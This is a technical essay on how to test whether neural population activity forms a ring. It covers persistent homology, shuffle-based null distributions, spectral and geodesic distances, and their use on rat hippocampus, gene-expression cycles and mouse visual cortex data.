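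The rats on the real track turned round and ran back rather than jumping, so the pairs that span a turn join moments that followed one another. But the states at those moments may not be similar, because the population's activity may change abruptly when the rat stops to drink or sets off again. Pairing by time would pull the states on either side of such a change together. To check for this, an analyst could remove every positive pair that spans a turn and retrain the model. If the two strands still met at the ends, the cause would more likely be the activity there.

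### What to put into a matching test

A test in the original space has to use the encoder's input. For the rat recordings, that input was a window of ten bins, or 250 ms, which gives each point 480 to 1,200 coordinates. Computing a barcode from single bins would test a different point cloud, with much less information in each point.

The difference is large because CA1 neurons fire slowly. *Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus* (Nakai, Kitanishi and Mizuseki, 2024) reports a mean firing rate of 1.43 spikes per second in CA1. At that rate, 48 neurons together fire an average of 1.7 spikes per 25 ms bin, and about 18 percent of bins contain no spikes if the spikes are independent.

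Silent bins can destroy a loop because they all lie at the origin, wherever the rat is on the track. Two bins that each contain one spike, from different neurons, are $\sqrt2$ apart, but each is only 1 away from the origin. As the scale grows, the points therefore link to the origin before they link to one another, and the origin fills the hole that a ring would leave. If single bins show no loop, this may reflect the bin size more than the hippocampus.

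Stacking ten raw bins into one long vector causes a different problem. A spike in the fifth bin of one window is in the fourth bin of the window that starts 25 ms later. The two windows share nine bins, but a shared spike has a different coordinate in each, so the distance between the windows can be as large as between unrelated windows. An encoder can learn to ignore such small shifts. Without one, the analyst has to smooth the spikes over time before measuring straight-line distances, and the amount of smoothing is one more choice that affects the barcode.

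Time windows can also create loops of their own. Take a population in which all neurons rise and fall together. In single bins, the activity moves back and forth along a line. A window also records whether the activity is rising or falling, so the two halves of the cycle separate and the line opens into an ellipse. For a signal $\cos\theta$ that advances by an angle $\phi$ per bin, the longest and shortest radii of the ellipse for ten bins are

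$$r_{\pm}=\sqrt{5\pm\frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{\sin 10\phi}{\sin\phi}\right|}$$

The result depends on how much of a cycle fits into the 250 ms:

| Period of the signal | Cycles per window | Longest radius | Shortest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 2 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 1 s | 0.25 | 2.86 | 1.34 |
| 10 s | 0.025 | 3.16 | 0.14 |

The first row is a perfect circle. This matters for these data because a running rat's hippocampus has a strong rhythm of about 8 cycles per second, the theta rhythm, so a barcode of the windows could show a loop that reflects the phase of theta and has nothing to do with the track. The last row is closer to the timescale of a round trip. A signal that rose and fell once in 10 seconds would give an ellipse 22 times as long as it is wide, and a little noise would fill its hole, so windows of this length would hardly turn a slow back-and-forth movement into a ring.

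Theta is an unlikely source of the ring in the published embedding, because the ring's angle matched the rat's position, and theta's phase goes through many cycles in one run. The analyst would have to check the angle again in the original space. The analyst could also sum each neuron's spikes over the 250 ms window instead of stacking the bins, which gives one coordinate per neuron and discards the order within the window. An 8 Hz oscillation completes two cycles in that time and cancels out in the sum, so a loop that remains in the summed counts does not come from that rhythm.

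### Two ways of shuffling

The T-maze study by Nakai and colleagues used a different null distribution. The rats ran from a start box up a stem, turned left or right for water, alternating sides, and returned. The two routes share the stem, so they form a figure eight, which has two loops. The researchers recorded an average of 23 neurons per session from CA1 and 19 from the subiculum, which receives input from CA1.

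They counted spikes in bins of 512 ms, smoothed the square roots of the firing rates and reduced the activity to three dimensions with Isomap. Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022), in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, describe how Isomap estimates geodesic distances from a kNN graph and then looks for a low-dimensional layout that preserves them. Isomap uses no labels or positive pairs, and if the ends of a line are far apart in the graph, they should stay far apart in the layout. It is therefore less likely than CEBRA to join the ends of a line into a ring, although a false link in the graph could still join them.

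Before computing the barcode, Nakai and colleagues removed the sparsest 20 percent of points. For the null distribution, they used the common method of separate random time shifts, wrapping spikes that ran past the end of the session around to the start. They put the shifted data through the same steps, including Isomap, and repeated this 50 times. They counted a hole if it lasted longer than 99.9 percent of the holes in the shifted data. Both regions averaged two to three loops, roughly what a figure eight would give.

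The two null distributions address different hypotheses:

| | Shuffled labels | Separately shifted spike trains |
|---|---|---|
| What the shuffling breaks | the match between activity and behaviour | the coordination between neurons |
| What it leaves intact | all the neural activity | each neuron's own firing pattern |
| Hypothesis a long bar rejects | the activity is unrelated to the labels | the neurons fire independently of one another |
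| A false ring that could still pass | a line with ordered, circular labels | a line of coordinated activity that the reduction closes |

The last row shows that neither kind of shuffling can make up for testing in the wrong space. If neurons fire one after another along an open line and a reduction bends that line into a ring, separate shifts would destroy the neurons' coordination, and with it both the line and the ring. The real data would then seem to contain a significant loop. The same null distribution is much more useful without the reduction, because the loop it tests is then in the activity itself.

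Rejecting independence also does not show whether the coordination comes from the network or from its input, because shifting each cell's activity separately would break up a sequence of place cells in either case.

For windows of ten bins, the analyst should shift the spike trains before cutting them into windows. Each neuron then keeps its own rhythm, so a steady theta oscillation would also produce loops in the shifted data and raise the threshold. If the frequency drifts, the neurons no longer stay synchronized after the shifts, and the threshold protects less against loops caused by theta.

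Very regular behaviour can make this test too strict. If a rat took exactly the same time for every lap, each neuron would repeat its firing once per lap, even after any shift. The shifted population would then return to its starting state once per lap and also trace a closed curve, so a real ring might not stand out. Rats vary their speed and pause at the water, which reduces the problem, but the shifted data may still retain some of the lap structure.

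Nakai and colleagues also used a less strict threshold than CEBRA's. Their figure of 99.9 percent refers to holes, not to datasets. They found at least 100 holes of each kind in every shifted dataset, and one in a thousand of these exceeds the threshold, so a shifted dataset contains at least 0.1 "significant" loops on average. With CEBRA's threshold, the chance of any significant loop in another shuffled embedding is about 0.002. The weaker threshold still cannot explain the T-maze result. At 0.1 false loops per session, the 13 CA1 sessions would contain one or two in total, while the researchers found two to three in an average session.

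The reduction to three dimensions is a greater concern. Before applying Isomap, Nakai and colleagues estimated the dimension of the activity at about 3.1 for CA1 and 5.2 for the subiculum. Three dimensions are therefore about enough for CA1 but too few for the subiculum, where parts of the activity that are separate in the full space may overlap in the layout. That overlap could have produced some of the loops there.

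### Evidence closer to the activity

Studies of other animals on linear tracks support parts of the case for a hippocampal ring. In *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019) imaged 452 to 547 CA1 neurons in each of four mice running back and forth on a 96 cm track. They reduced the dimensionality of the activity with Laplacian Eigenmaps, which keeps neighbouring points close together and uses no labels. The population cycled repeatedly through a few distinct states, with separate states for running left and running right and for drinking and turning at each end.

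When Rubin and colleagues analysed the two running directions separately, the activity for each had one component, no holes and a dimension close to one. It therefore formed a line, as the two-strand account predicts. The two lines could connect through the drinking and turning states, which the population passes through between runs. But the population seemed to jump between states, and gaps delay the birth of a loop. If the widest gap is about equal to the distance between the strands in the middle of the track, the loop will be short-lived or absent, even though the states always follow one another in the same order.

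The same study shows that behaviour does not determine the shape of the activity. Rubin and colleagues imaged three mice on the same task in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. The two ends of the track shared the same states there, and one round trip took the population through the cycle twice. Any ring in that region would close after each run instead of each round trip. A model based only on the rat's position and direction could not predict this difference.

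*Cell-type-specific manifold analysis discloses independent geometric transformations in the hippocampal spatial code* (2025) reports rings more directly. In mice on a linear track, the activity of CA1 pyramidal cells in the deep and superficial layers formed three-dimensional rings that encoded position and running direction. Changing the track's orientation rotated and shifted the ring from the deep cells, while the ring from the superficial cells was more stable. These changes did not appear when the researchers analysed the entire CA1 population. The rings support the CEBRA result, but they too describe activity after dimensionality reduction, since three dimensions are far fewer than the number of cells in such a population. A barcode would also not show the rotation or the shift, because neither changes the distances between points.

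Rubin and colleagues and Nakai and colleagues also measured topology in dimensionality-reduced data. Together, these studies make a ring in CA1 plausible and make it unlikely that the whole structure is an artifact of CEBRA's labels, but they do not replace a barcode computed from the rats' ten-bin windows.

Another approach looks at which place cells fire together, so it needs neither the reduction nor the comparison of moments. In *A Topological Paradigm for Hippocampal Spatial Map Formation Using Persistent Homology*, Dabaghian, Mémoli and colleagues (2012) hypothesized that the timing of this shared firing carries the spatial information. *The importance of forgetting* describes how earlier researchers used homology to count the obstacles in an arena that a rodent was exploring, starting from spike trains and without knowing beforehand where each cell fires. On the linear track, cells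 for the outward run would form one chain and cells for the return run another. The chains would form a loop only if, at each end of the track, some cells fired together with cells from both. The analyst would still have to decide how close in time two spikes must be to count as shared firing.

A simpler check uses the original population vectors. At each position, the analyst averages the activity separately for outward and return runs and measures the distance between the two averages. In a ring, the distance is large in the middle of the track and small at the ends. The activity forms two lines if the distance is large everywhere and one line if it is small everywhere.

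Sun and colleagues similarly compared two virtual tracks that looked the same except at one cue, using thousands of CA1 cells in each of 11 mice. As the mice learned the task, activity on the two tracks became nearly uncorrelated in most places, but in most mice it remained correlated at the beginning and the end. Two strands of activity that separate and rejoin in this way can enclose a loop, even though no single trial goes round it. The comparison relies on averages, so scatter between individual moments could still prevent the loop from showing up in a barcode.

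Even if a barcode of the original windows confirmed the ring, its shape would probably depend on the track. Nakai and colleagues found a figure eight in the T-maze but a square in an open arena, where the rats could go anywhere. If the network held its states on a fixed ring, the shape should not change with the environment.

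## A noisy circle in fifty dimensions: when the direct test misses a real loop

A barcode computed from the rats' ten-bin windows might show no loop. Whether that would count against the hippocampal ring depends on how often the direct test misses a real ring. Damrich and colleagues measured this on synthetic shapes. When noise kept ordinary persistent homology from detecting a circle, two-dimensional embeddings of the same points often still showed it.

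### The circle and the score

The main dataset has 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Damrich and colleagues placed the circle at a random orientation in a space of up to 50 dimensions and added independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation σ between 0 and 0.35.

To compare methods, they needed a measure of how clearly the true loop stands out from the short bars in the barcode. If a shape has $m$ true holes and $p_m$ is the $m$-th largest persistence, the detection score is

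$$s_m=\frac{p_m-p_{m+1}}{p_m}$$

A circle has one loop, so $m=1$. If the longest bar has length 1.2 and the next 0.3, the score is 0.75. If both are equally long, the score is 0. Damrich and colleagues also set the score to 0 when every bar ends at less than 1.25 times the scale at which it starts. Without this rule, a barcode with only a few very short bars could get a high score by chance.

The score compares bars within one barcode, so it needs no shuffled data, but it requires knowing the number of true holes. It is therefore better suited to grading methods than to finding loops in a new recording. One could instead estimate the number from the data by treating every bar above the widest gap in persistence as real, but this can mislead. With one of the alternative distances in the benchmark and σ = 0.3, the widest gap came after the first bar in nine of ten runs, as it should for a circle,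 but in eight of them the longest bar was clearly a noise loop.

With straight-line distances in 50 dimensions, the detection score fell to zero when σ reached about 0.2. With σ fixed at 0.25, the test missed the loop in about 30 or more dimensions.

### Why the loop disappears

Let δ be the true distance between two points on the circle, and Δ their distance after noise. The noise in the two points differs by a random amount with variance 2σ² in each of the $d$ coordinates, which gives

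$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]=\delta^2+2d\sigma^2,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\Delta^2)=8d\sigma^4+8\delta^2\sigma^2$$

For $d=50$ and $\sigma=0.25$, noise adds 6.25 to the average squared distance between two points, while the largest squared distance on the circle without noise is 4. With noise, two points from the same place on the circle end up about 2.5 apart, and two from opposite places about 3.2 apart.

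If the added 6.25 were the same for every pair, it would do limited harm, because the order of the distances would not change. The barcode would still contain only the real loop, but that loop would last from 2.5 to 3.04 instead of from almost zero to 1.73, and the 1.25 rule would discard it.

The variance changes the order of the distances. At this noise level, the squared distance has a standard deviation of 1.25 for points at the same place and 1.89 for opposite points. If these fluctuations are roughly normal, two opposite points appear closer together than two points at the same place about 4 percent of the time. With almost half a million pairs, many such errors occur, creating false loops and shortening the true one.

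The two failure points in the benchmark fit this account. Noise adds 4.0 to the squared distance at σ = 0.2 in 50 dimensions and 3.75 at σ = 0.25 in 30 dimensions, both about equal to the largest true squared distance. Averaging four independent measurements of each point would halve σ and cut the added amount to a quarter.

In two dimensions, noise destroys the loop by pushing points into the middle of the circle, where they fill the hole early, whereas in 50 dimensions the middle stays empty. Methods designed for stray points therefore help in two dimensions but not in 50. One of them, distance-to-measure (DTM), increases the distances of points that have no close neighbours. When Damrich and colleagues scattered up to 200 stray points around the two-dimensional circle, DTM still found the loop at all noise levels. In 50 dimensions it lost the loop at σ of about 0.15, a lower noise level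 than for straight-line distance. The 1.25 rule was partly responsible, but even without it DTM did little better than straight-line distance.

### Whether extra neurons add signal

In the benchmark, the circle stays the same size however many dimensions surround it, so each new dimension adds only noise. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) kept the number of points fixed and let the number of noisy dimensions grow without bound. They proved that the bars then move to ever larger scales while their lengths stay bounded, so the barcode no longer describes the original shape.

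A recording may behave differently, since a new neuron can carry signal too. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, analysed data in which each coordinate is a random function of the hidden variable, such as a position on a circle. In their model, with $p$ coordinates,

$$\frac{\|y_i-y_j\|^2}{p}\approx 2\sigma^2+\frac{\|u_i-u_j\|^2}{p}$$

Here $y_i$ is the noisy data point, and $u_i$ is the position of its hidden state on the underlying shape. Noise still adds a constant, but the signal now grows with it and the fluctuations average out. The approximation holds when $p_{\text{int}}$, the total variance divided by the variance in the most variable direction, is much larger than the logarithm of the number of points, which is about 7 for 1,000 points. In the paper's example of a circle with 1,000 points, the shape emerged as the number of coordinates rose from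 3 to 8 to 20.

The formulas for the noisy circle show how much the assumption matters. In each row below, σ is 0.25:

| Data | Largest true squared distance | Added by noise | Chance that opposite points appear closer than points at the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 coordinates | 4 | 6.25 | about 4% |
| 500 coordinates, same signal | 4 | 62.5 | about 24% |
| 500 coordinates, ten times the signal | 40 | 62.5 | less than 1 in 10 million |

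A population in which every neuron responds to head direction resembles the third row, while one in which a few neurons respond and hundreds do something unrelated is closer to the second. Removing the unrelated neurons would help, but choosing neurons by how well they follow a circular label would make the test depend on the label, which it was meant to avoid.

The third row also shows a weakness of the 1.25 rule, which would reject this loop even though the order of the distances is almost intact. Because of the constant shift, the loop ends at only about 1.2 times the scale at which it starts. A null distribution from shuffled data avoids this problem because the shuffled points contain similar noise.

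Another option is to remove noise with PCA before computing distances. In the 50-dimensional example, the two directions that contain the circle have a variance of about 0.56 each, and the other 48 have about 0.06 each. With 1,000 points, PCA can easily separate them. Keeping two components reduces the squared distance added by noise from 6.25 to about 0.25, and keeping six reduces it to about 1.

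Hiraoka and colleagues recommend a version of PCA that rescales the components to equal variance. They proved that it keeps the error in the barcode bounded, but the proof shows that the barcode of the reduced data approaches that of reduced pure noise, so in this limit the method does not recover the shape. In the benchmark, where there were far more points than dimensions, PCA did about as well as the best methods on the circle, but worse on two linked circles and on a circle pinched in the middle like a pair of eyeglasses. The rescaling brought no consistent benefit. Results also depended on keeping the right number of components, which an analyst would not normally know.

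This complicates the earlier advice to check whether a loop persists as the number of components grows. A coil that only looks like a ring opens when the component along its axis is added, whereas noise gradually obscures a real ring as components with little signal are added. A disappearing loop is therefore stronger evidence of a projection artifact if one can identify the component that opens it.

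### Distances that average over many paths

Even when noise makes all distances similar, a point's nearest neighbours still tend to come from its own part of the circle. Damrich and colleagues therefore discarded the original distances, kept only a kNN graph, and measured new distances using random walks on it.

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if points $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, let $w_i$ be the number of links at point $i$, and let $V$ be the sum of all the $w_i$. A walker at $i$ follows one of its links at random, and $P^t_{il}$ is the probability that it is at point $l$ after $t$ steps. The diffusion distance is

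$$D_{ij}(t)=\sqrt{V\sum_l\frac{\big(P^t_{il}-P^t_{jl}\big)^2}{w_l}}$$

Two points are close by this measure if walkers starting from them are likely to reach the same places. The analyst has to choose the number of steps, $t$, and Damrich and colleagues used 8 and 64.

Effective resistance does not require this choice. Its name comes from treating every link as an electrical resistor of one ohm, so that each additional route between two points lowers the resistance between them. If $H_{ij}$ is the average number of steps a walker needs to get from $i$ to $j$, the resistance is

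$$\tilde R_{ij}=\frac{H_{ij}+H_{ji}}{V}$$

In a large graph this quantity is close to $1/w_i+1/w_j$, which depends on how many links each point has and hardly at all on where the points are. Damrich and colleagues therefore used a corrected version, which for a graph without links from a point to itself is

$$R_{ij}=\tilde R_{ij}-\frac1{w_i}-\frac1{w_j}+\frac{2a_{ij}}{w_iw_j}$$

They also showed that, apart from a constant factor, the corrected resistance is the sum of the squared diffusion distances at all times from one step onwards, including half-steps. The formula allows half-steps even though a walker cannot take them. The correction removes only the most local terms, at times 0 and 1/2.

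A denser version of the 12-point circle shows what the correction does. Replace each point by a tight group of ten, and link every point to the other nine in its group and to all 20 in the two neighbouring groups. The resistances are then:

| Pair of points | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| same group | 0.0667 | 0.0001 |
| neighbouring groups | 0.0692 | 0.0026 |
| opposite groups | 0.0900 | 0.0210 |

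Without the correction, opposite points are only a third farther apart than points in the same group. With it, the circle is plain.

Adding one stray link between two points in opposite groups cuts the shortest path between them from six links to one, and between other points in those two groups from six to three. The corrected resistance falls only from 0.0210 to 0.0181 between the joined points, and to 0.0205 between the others. This is because 100 links already join each pair of neighbouring groups, so one more link across the middle carries little of the current.

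The protection depends on those parallel links. On the original chain of 12 single points, a link across the middle cuts the corrected resistance between its ends from 2 to 0.31. This distorts the resistance as badly as it distorts the shortest path. Damrich and colleagues tested a dense case, with 1,000 points on a noisy circle in two dimensions and k = 15. Adding ten random links badly distorted the geodesic distances but barely affected the effective resistance.

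Corrected resistance is not a distance in the strict sense. It can be zero for two different points, and going through a third point can be shorter than going directly. Persistent homology still works because it needs only an order in which to add links. *Topological data analysis using persistent discrete homology* (2025) changed the method of counting holes instead of the distance. It reports no gain in robustness to noise for ordinary distances, but a clear gain under mild noise for distances that allow shortcuts through a third point. Combining its method with corrected resistance might therefore be worthwhile.

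### The circle, the torus and the sphere

On the circle in 50 dimensions, the distances performed as follows:

| Distance given to persistent homology | Result as noise increases |
|---|---|
| Straight-line | score reaches zero at σ of about 0.2 |
| DTM | score reaches zero at σ of about 0.15 |
| Geodesic | slightly better than straight-line |
| Distance in a two-dimensional UMAP or t-SNE embedding | very good |
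| Effective resistance or diffusion distance | almost perfect up to σ of about 0.3 |

Each result uses the method's best setting, chosen with knowledge of the right answer. This probably did not favour the spectral distances, since Damrich and colleagues tried two settings for effective resistance, four for diffusion distance and 24 for DTM. In a wider check, both spectral distances beat straight-line distance for all but the most extreme values of k and $t$.

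In tests with up to 5,000 dimensions, spectral distances found the circle in more than ten times as many dimensions as straight-line distance did, but they also failed as the number of dimensions grew.

The torus was harder. With 1,000 points, effective resistance was only as good as straight-line distance at finding the two loops, and diffusion distance was worse. Diffusion distance gives little weight to patterns that fade quickly as the walkers spread. The shorter loop, which goes around the tube, corresponds to patterns that fade faster than those for the loop along the tube, and they had almost vanished after eight steps. With two steps, diffusion distance did as well as the other two. With 5,000 points, all methods improved and the spectral distances did best.

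Such dense sampling takes a lot of computing time. Finding loops took about 12 seconds with 1,000 points and about two minutes with 2,000. Looking for cavities in 1,000 points on a sphere took more than an hour on average. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers rarely apply persistent homology to more than about 1,000 points or look for holes beyond loops. For long recordings, Damrich and colleagues suggest computing the distances from all the points and then selecting a subset for the barcode, so that the graph would keep the benefit of dense sampling.

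The negative control was a sphere, which has no loop. All methods passed, but the control is weaker than it seems because the score for one loop is low both when there is no loop and when there are many false loops of similar length. In some UMAP embeddings, the surface of the sphere broke into fragments and produced many loops, and the score did not penalise this.

The five shapes did not include an open curve whose ends might join, which is the case most relevant to a contrastive embedding. In the noiseless line of 100 points, a graph with k = 4 has no link between the ends, so spectral distances keep them apart. A noisy curve whose ends come close together would be a more demanding control. If many links crossed the gap, the random walks would cross it too, and averaging over paths would strengthen the false loop.

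### Known cycles in gene activity

Damrich and colleagues also used six real datasets in which they knew what loops to expect. The data came from single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. As a cell prepares to divide, genes switch on and off in a repeating order, so cells caught at different stages should form a ring. Five of the six datasets should contain one such loop.

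The sixth dataset, from malaria parasites, should contain two loops. One is the cycle in which the parasite multiplies in red blood cells, and the other is its passage between mammal and mosquito. The two cycles share a stage, so together they resemble a figure eight. The data cover 1,787 cells and 5,156 genes. Persistent homology with the correlation distance, which earlier researchers had used for these data, did not find the right two loops. DTM found loops that followed the cycles only roughly. Effective resistance and diffusion distance, computed on a graph built from the same correlation distance, found both loops with scores above 0.9.

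Across all six datasets, the spectral distances scored higher than the alternatives. But only the malaria analysis used the full set of genes. Four of the others used 20 principal components of genes already linked to cell division, and the last used a ten-dimensional output of a neural network. These five datasets show that spectral distances help with noisy biological data, but they are weaker evidence about data with thousands of raw coordinates. Choosing genes linked to cell division also makes a cell-cycle loop easier to find. And because every dataset contained a cycle, the comparison provides little evidence about how often each method would report a loop in real data that had none.

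A high score did not guarantee the right loop. Damrich and colleagues traced the cells along each loop and found that, for several combinations of method and dataset, the longest bar belonged to a loop that did not follow the known cycle. *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings* (2026) makes the general point that persistence alone does not determine whether a feature is noise or scientifically meaningful. The equivalent check in a recording is to follow the moments around the loop and see whether the animal's direction, or whatever the loop supposedly represents, changes in the same order.

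Tracing a loop is ambiguous because many paths through the data surround the same hole. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* offers an alternative to persistent homology that gives each hole a single, standard description and runs much faster on large datasets. The standard description would make loops easier to inspect, but it would not by itself show whether they are real.

Another safeguard is to resample the data and keep only the loops that reappear. On the circle in 50 dimensions, the loop that reappeared most consistently under straight-line distance was a false one whenever σ was above 0.1, whereas under diffusion distance it was always the true one. Resampling can therefore help to confirm a loop, but only if the distance has preserved it. Resampling was also about 450 times slower than computing a single barcode, and the comparison used just three resamples.

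### When the embedding does better

Testing for loops in a UMAP or t-SNE embedding can be safer than testing in the original space. On the noisy circle, a barcode of the two-dimensional embedding was far more reliable than a barcode of the original points. On the gene data, the embeddings did better on average than straight-line distance but worse than the spectral distances.

This is because both methods begin with nearest neighbours. They pull neighbouring points together and largely ignore the exact distances between the rest, which noise corrupts most. The embedding can therefore remove noise as well as add distortion. If the embedding has a loop but a straight-line barcode of the original data has none, the loop may be false, as it was for the wrapped line, or noise may have hidden a real loop from the barcode.

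For the rat hippocampus, an empty barcode from 480 to 1,200 noisy coordinates would therefore be weak evidence against a ring. The analyst could estimate the size of the problem by adding a simulated ring of known strength to matched noise and running the same test. If the test misses the simulated ring, it can't rule out a real one of that strength. The simulation would need realistic spikes, because the noise in spike counts grows with the firing rate, whereas the benchmark used equal Gaussian noise in every coordinate.

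UMAP and t-SNE also failed in some cases, including on noiseless data. With t-SNE set to use very few neighbours, a noiseless circle became a wavy curve, and the narrow places between its bends produced extra loops. In one run with noise, t-SNE broke the circle apart. UMAP left a gap in the eyeglasses shape, so the longest bar belonged to a loop that cut across the narrow middle instead of going all the way round. It also broke the surface of the torus into pieces, which hid the cavity.

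These results do not transfer directly to CEBRA, which was not in the benchmark. UMAP and t-SNE choose neighbours by the distances between data points, while CEBRA chooses positive pairs by time or by labels. CEBRA may also suppress noise, because its encoder is trained to extract what paired moments have in common, but a circular label can make it join moments that are not neighbours in the activity. The benchmark is a reason not to dismiss a CEBRA ring after a failed Euclidean test, but the ring still needs a further test before it can be accepted.

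Spectral distances in the original space are the natural next test, since they use the same kind of neighbour information without forcing the data into two or three dimensions. For a recording, k needs to be chosen with some care, because the nearest neighbours of a moment in smoothed activity are often the moments just before and after it. If k is too small, the graph mostly follows time and hardly links one lap to another, and if k is too large, the graph may link separate parts of the ring. A loop is much harder to attribute to the settings if it appears over a broad range of k and exceeds a null distribution for which the graph is rebuilt from each shuffled dataset.

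Damrich and colleagues have no proof that spectral distances overcome high-dimensional noise, and no firm rule for choosing between the two distances. They lean towards effective resistance because it has only one setting and is less affected by outliers. They tested only data whose topology they already knew, and they name neural activity as one area where it is still unknown whether the method can find a loop that nobody has specified in advance.

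## Rotating images and mouse visual cortex: measuring distance along the data

Rotating a picture through 360° brings it back to where it started, so the rotated pictures form a ring. If a population's activity changes smoothly with the angle and differs between angles, it must form a ring too. Rotating pictures therefore provide a test on real neurons with a known answer. Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024), in *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, applied this test to the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Straight-line distance mostly gave several loops, whereas geodesic distance, which is measured along the data, gave the expected single loop with one exception.

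### How a curved ring misleads straight-line distance

Many V1 neurons respond most to one angle and less as the image turns away from it. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) models such populations with tuning curves that have the same shape but are centred on different angles. For bell-shaped curves of width σ, the number of principal components needed to capture a given share of the variance grows as 1/σ. Sharply tuned neurons therefore produce a ring that bends through many dimensions, even though one angle is enough to specify any point on it.

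If the preferred angles are evenly spread and σ is small compared with a full turn, the straight-line distance between the responses to two angles Δ apart is approximately

$$D(\Delta)=D_{\max}\sqrt{1-e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}}$$

For σ = 20°, the straight-line distance is 25 percent of its maximum at 10° and 95 percent at 60°. It therefore barely distinguishes angles 60° apart from angles 180° apart. The order of the distances is still correct, so without noise the barcode contains the loop. But noise that changes the longer distances by only about 5 percent can reverse their order.

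The problem is worse if the ring bends back towards itself. Some V1 neurons respond almost equally to a grating, which is a pattern of parallel stripes, and to the same grating turned by 180°. They bring the responses to opposite angles closer together. A simple ring with this property is

$$x(\theta)=(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ 2\cos2\theta,\ 2\sin2\theta)$$

The first two coordinates repeat after a full turn. The other two are larger and repeat after half a turn. With 36 evenly spaced points, neighbours are 0.72 apart and points a quarter of a turn apart are 4.24 apart, but opposite points are only 2.00 apart.

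Straight-line distance gives this folded ring two long bars. The first begins at 0.72, when neighbouring points link up into the full ring. The second begins at 2.00, when every point links to its opposite and a path can go halfway round the ring and then jump back to its start. Going round the full ring is now equivalent to going round this half-turn loop twice. Software usually counts loops modulo 2, which treats twice round as zero, so the bar for the full ring ends at 2.11. The half-turn loop lasts until 3.87, and the analyst sees two loops in data that contain one. Counting modulo 3 gives a single long bar from 0.72 to 3.87.

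### Shortest paths through a graph

Geodesic distance adds up short straight-line steps between neighboring points instead of measuring one long straight line. Each link in the kNN graph is as long as the straight-line distance between its ends, and the shortest path lengths between points replace the straight-line distances as the input to persistent homology. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) used such paths in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* to study how a dataset's topology changes from layer to layer in a trained network.

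On the folded ring, the result depends on which links enter the graph:

| Distance | Long bars |
|---|---|
| Straight-line | 0.72 to 2.11, and 2.00 to 3.87 |
| Geodesic, k = 4 | 0.72 to 8.47 |
| Geodesic, k = 4, plus one link between opposite points | 0.72 to 4.95, and 2.00 to 4.95 |
| Geodesic, k = 5 | 0.72 to 2.72, and 2.00 to 4.95 |

With k = 4, each point links only to the two nearest points on each side. Opposite points are then 12.70 apart along the graph, and the barcode has one very long bar. A single wrong link splits the loop in two. With k = 5, every point has a wrong link, because its fifth nearest neighbour is the opposite point.

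A small k therefore protects against shortcuts, but if k is too small, the graph can split into separate pieces with no path between them. Beshkov and colleagues started with k = 4 and calculated every distance they could. If any were missing, they raised k by one and calculated only those, repeating this until none were missing. This way, a link that first appears at k = 5 can't shorten a distance already measured at k = 4, and a few outlying points don't raise the k used for the rest of the data.

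This procedure joins all the pieces even if the activity consists of several separate ones, and the first link between two pieces may be a shortcut. The finished table also mixes distances from different graphs, so the direct distance between two points can be longer than a route through a third, as with corrected resistance.

The adaptive step does not by itself close an open line into a ring. The k = 4 graph of the 100-point line is already connected, so no distance is missing and the procedure does not add a link between the ends.

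### One loop for a rotating picture

The V1 data came from a public set of recordings made with two-photon imaging, which measures neural activity by fluorescence. Each recording contains up to 50,000 neurons, and the analysis used about 18,600 on average. The mice kept their heads still and watched images at random angles between 0° and 360°. Most images stayed on the screen for 750 ms, followed by about 650 ms of grey. Between three and six mice saw each of the eight kinds of image. Seven were gratings that differed in size, duration, motion or contrast, and the eighth was a small picture of the cartoon character Minnie, which has no obvious rotational symmetry.

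Beshkov and colleagues divided the angles into 126 bins and averaged each neuron's responses within each bin. For each mouse and kind of image, this gave a point cloud of 126 points, each with one coordinate per neuron. They computed the distances and the barcode without first reducing the number of dimensions.

Averaging by angle uses the labels only to decide which responses go into the same average. Unlike CEBRA, it does not use them to pull neighbouring angles together. If the activity were unrelated to the angle, the averages for neighbouring angles would be no more alike than those for distant ones. But averaging removes the variation between responses to the same angle, so the test concerns only the average responses, and single responses may lie far from the ring.

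To build a null distribution, Beshkov and colleagues shuffled each neuron's responses independently 1,000 times. After each shuffle, they divided the barcode by its largest value and recorded the longest bar. They counted a loop in the real data if its bar was longer than 99.83 percent of the recorded bars, a strict threshold that accounted for the number of datasets tested.

Random shifts, which many studies use with recordings over time, would not work here. Shifting a neuron's responses by a random angle only moves the centre of its tuning curve, so the shifted population would still trace a ring. Full shuffling destroys the tuning curves, so a loop that passes the test shows that the responses change in an orderly way from one angle to the next. It does not show that the neurons are coordinated beyond their individual tuning.

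With geodesic distance, the test found one loop for every kind of grating and for Minnie, except in one low-contrast dataset, where it found two. Responses are weak at 5 percent contrast, so noise has more influence on which points become neighbours. In the folded ring, one wrong link split the loop in two. Something similar may have happened here, but the two loops alone don't establish the cause.

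With straight-line distance, most datasets had three or more significant loops. In tests with fewer neurons or wider bins, straight-line distance also produced two long bars instead of one, and adding neurons or angles did not help. The folded ring has two long bars, and because the analysis counted loops modulo 2, the second bar in V1 could have the same cause. Repeating the count modulo 3 would test this, because the two bars should merge if the second comes from half-turn paths.

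The single loop found with all the neurons does not show how many times the activity goes round it in one turn of the image. The activity of neurons that respond equally to opposite angles traces the same loop twice per turn, but the Betti numbers are the same as for a loop traced once. To separate the two cases, Beshkov and colleagues grouped the neurons by their tuning and repeated the analysis with only 180° of angles. When they based the groups on fitted tuning curves, the loop disappeared for direction cells, which mostly had one preferred angle, but remained for orientation cells, which had two similar peaks about 180° apart.

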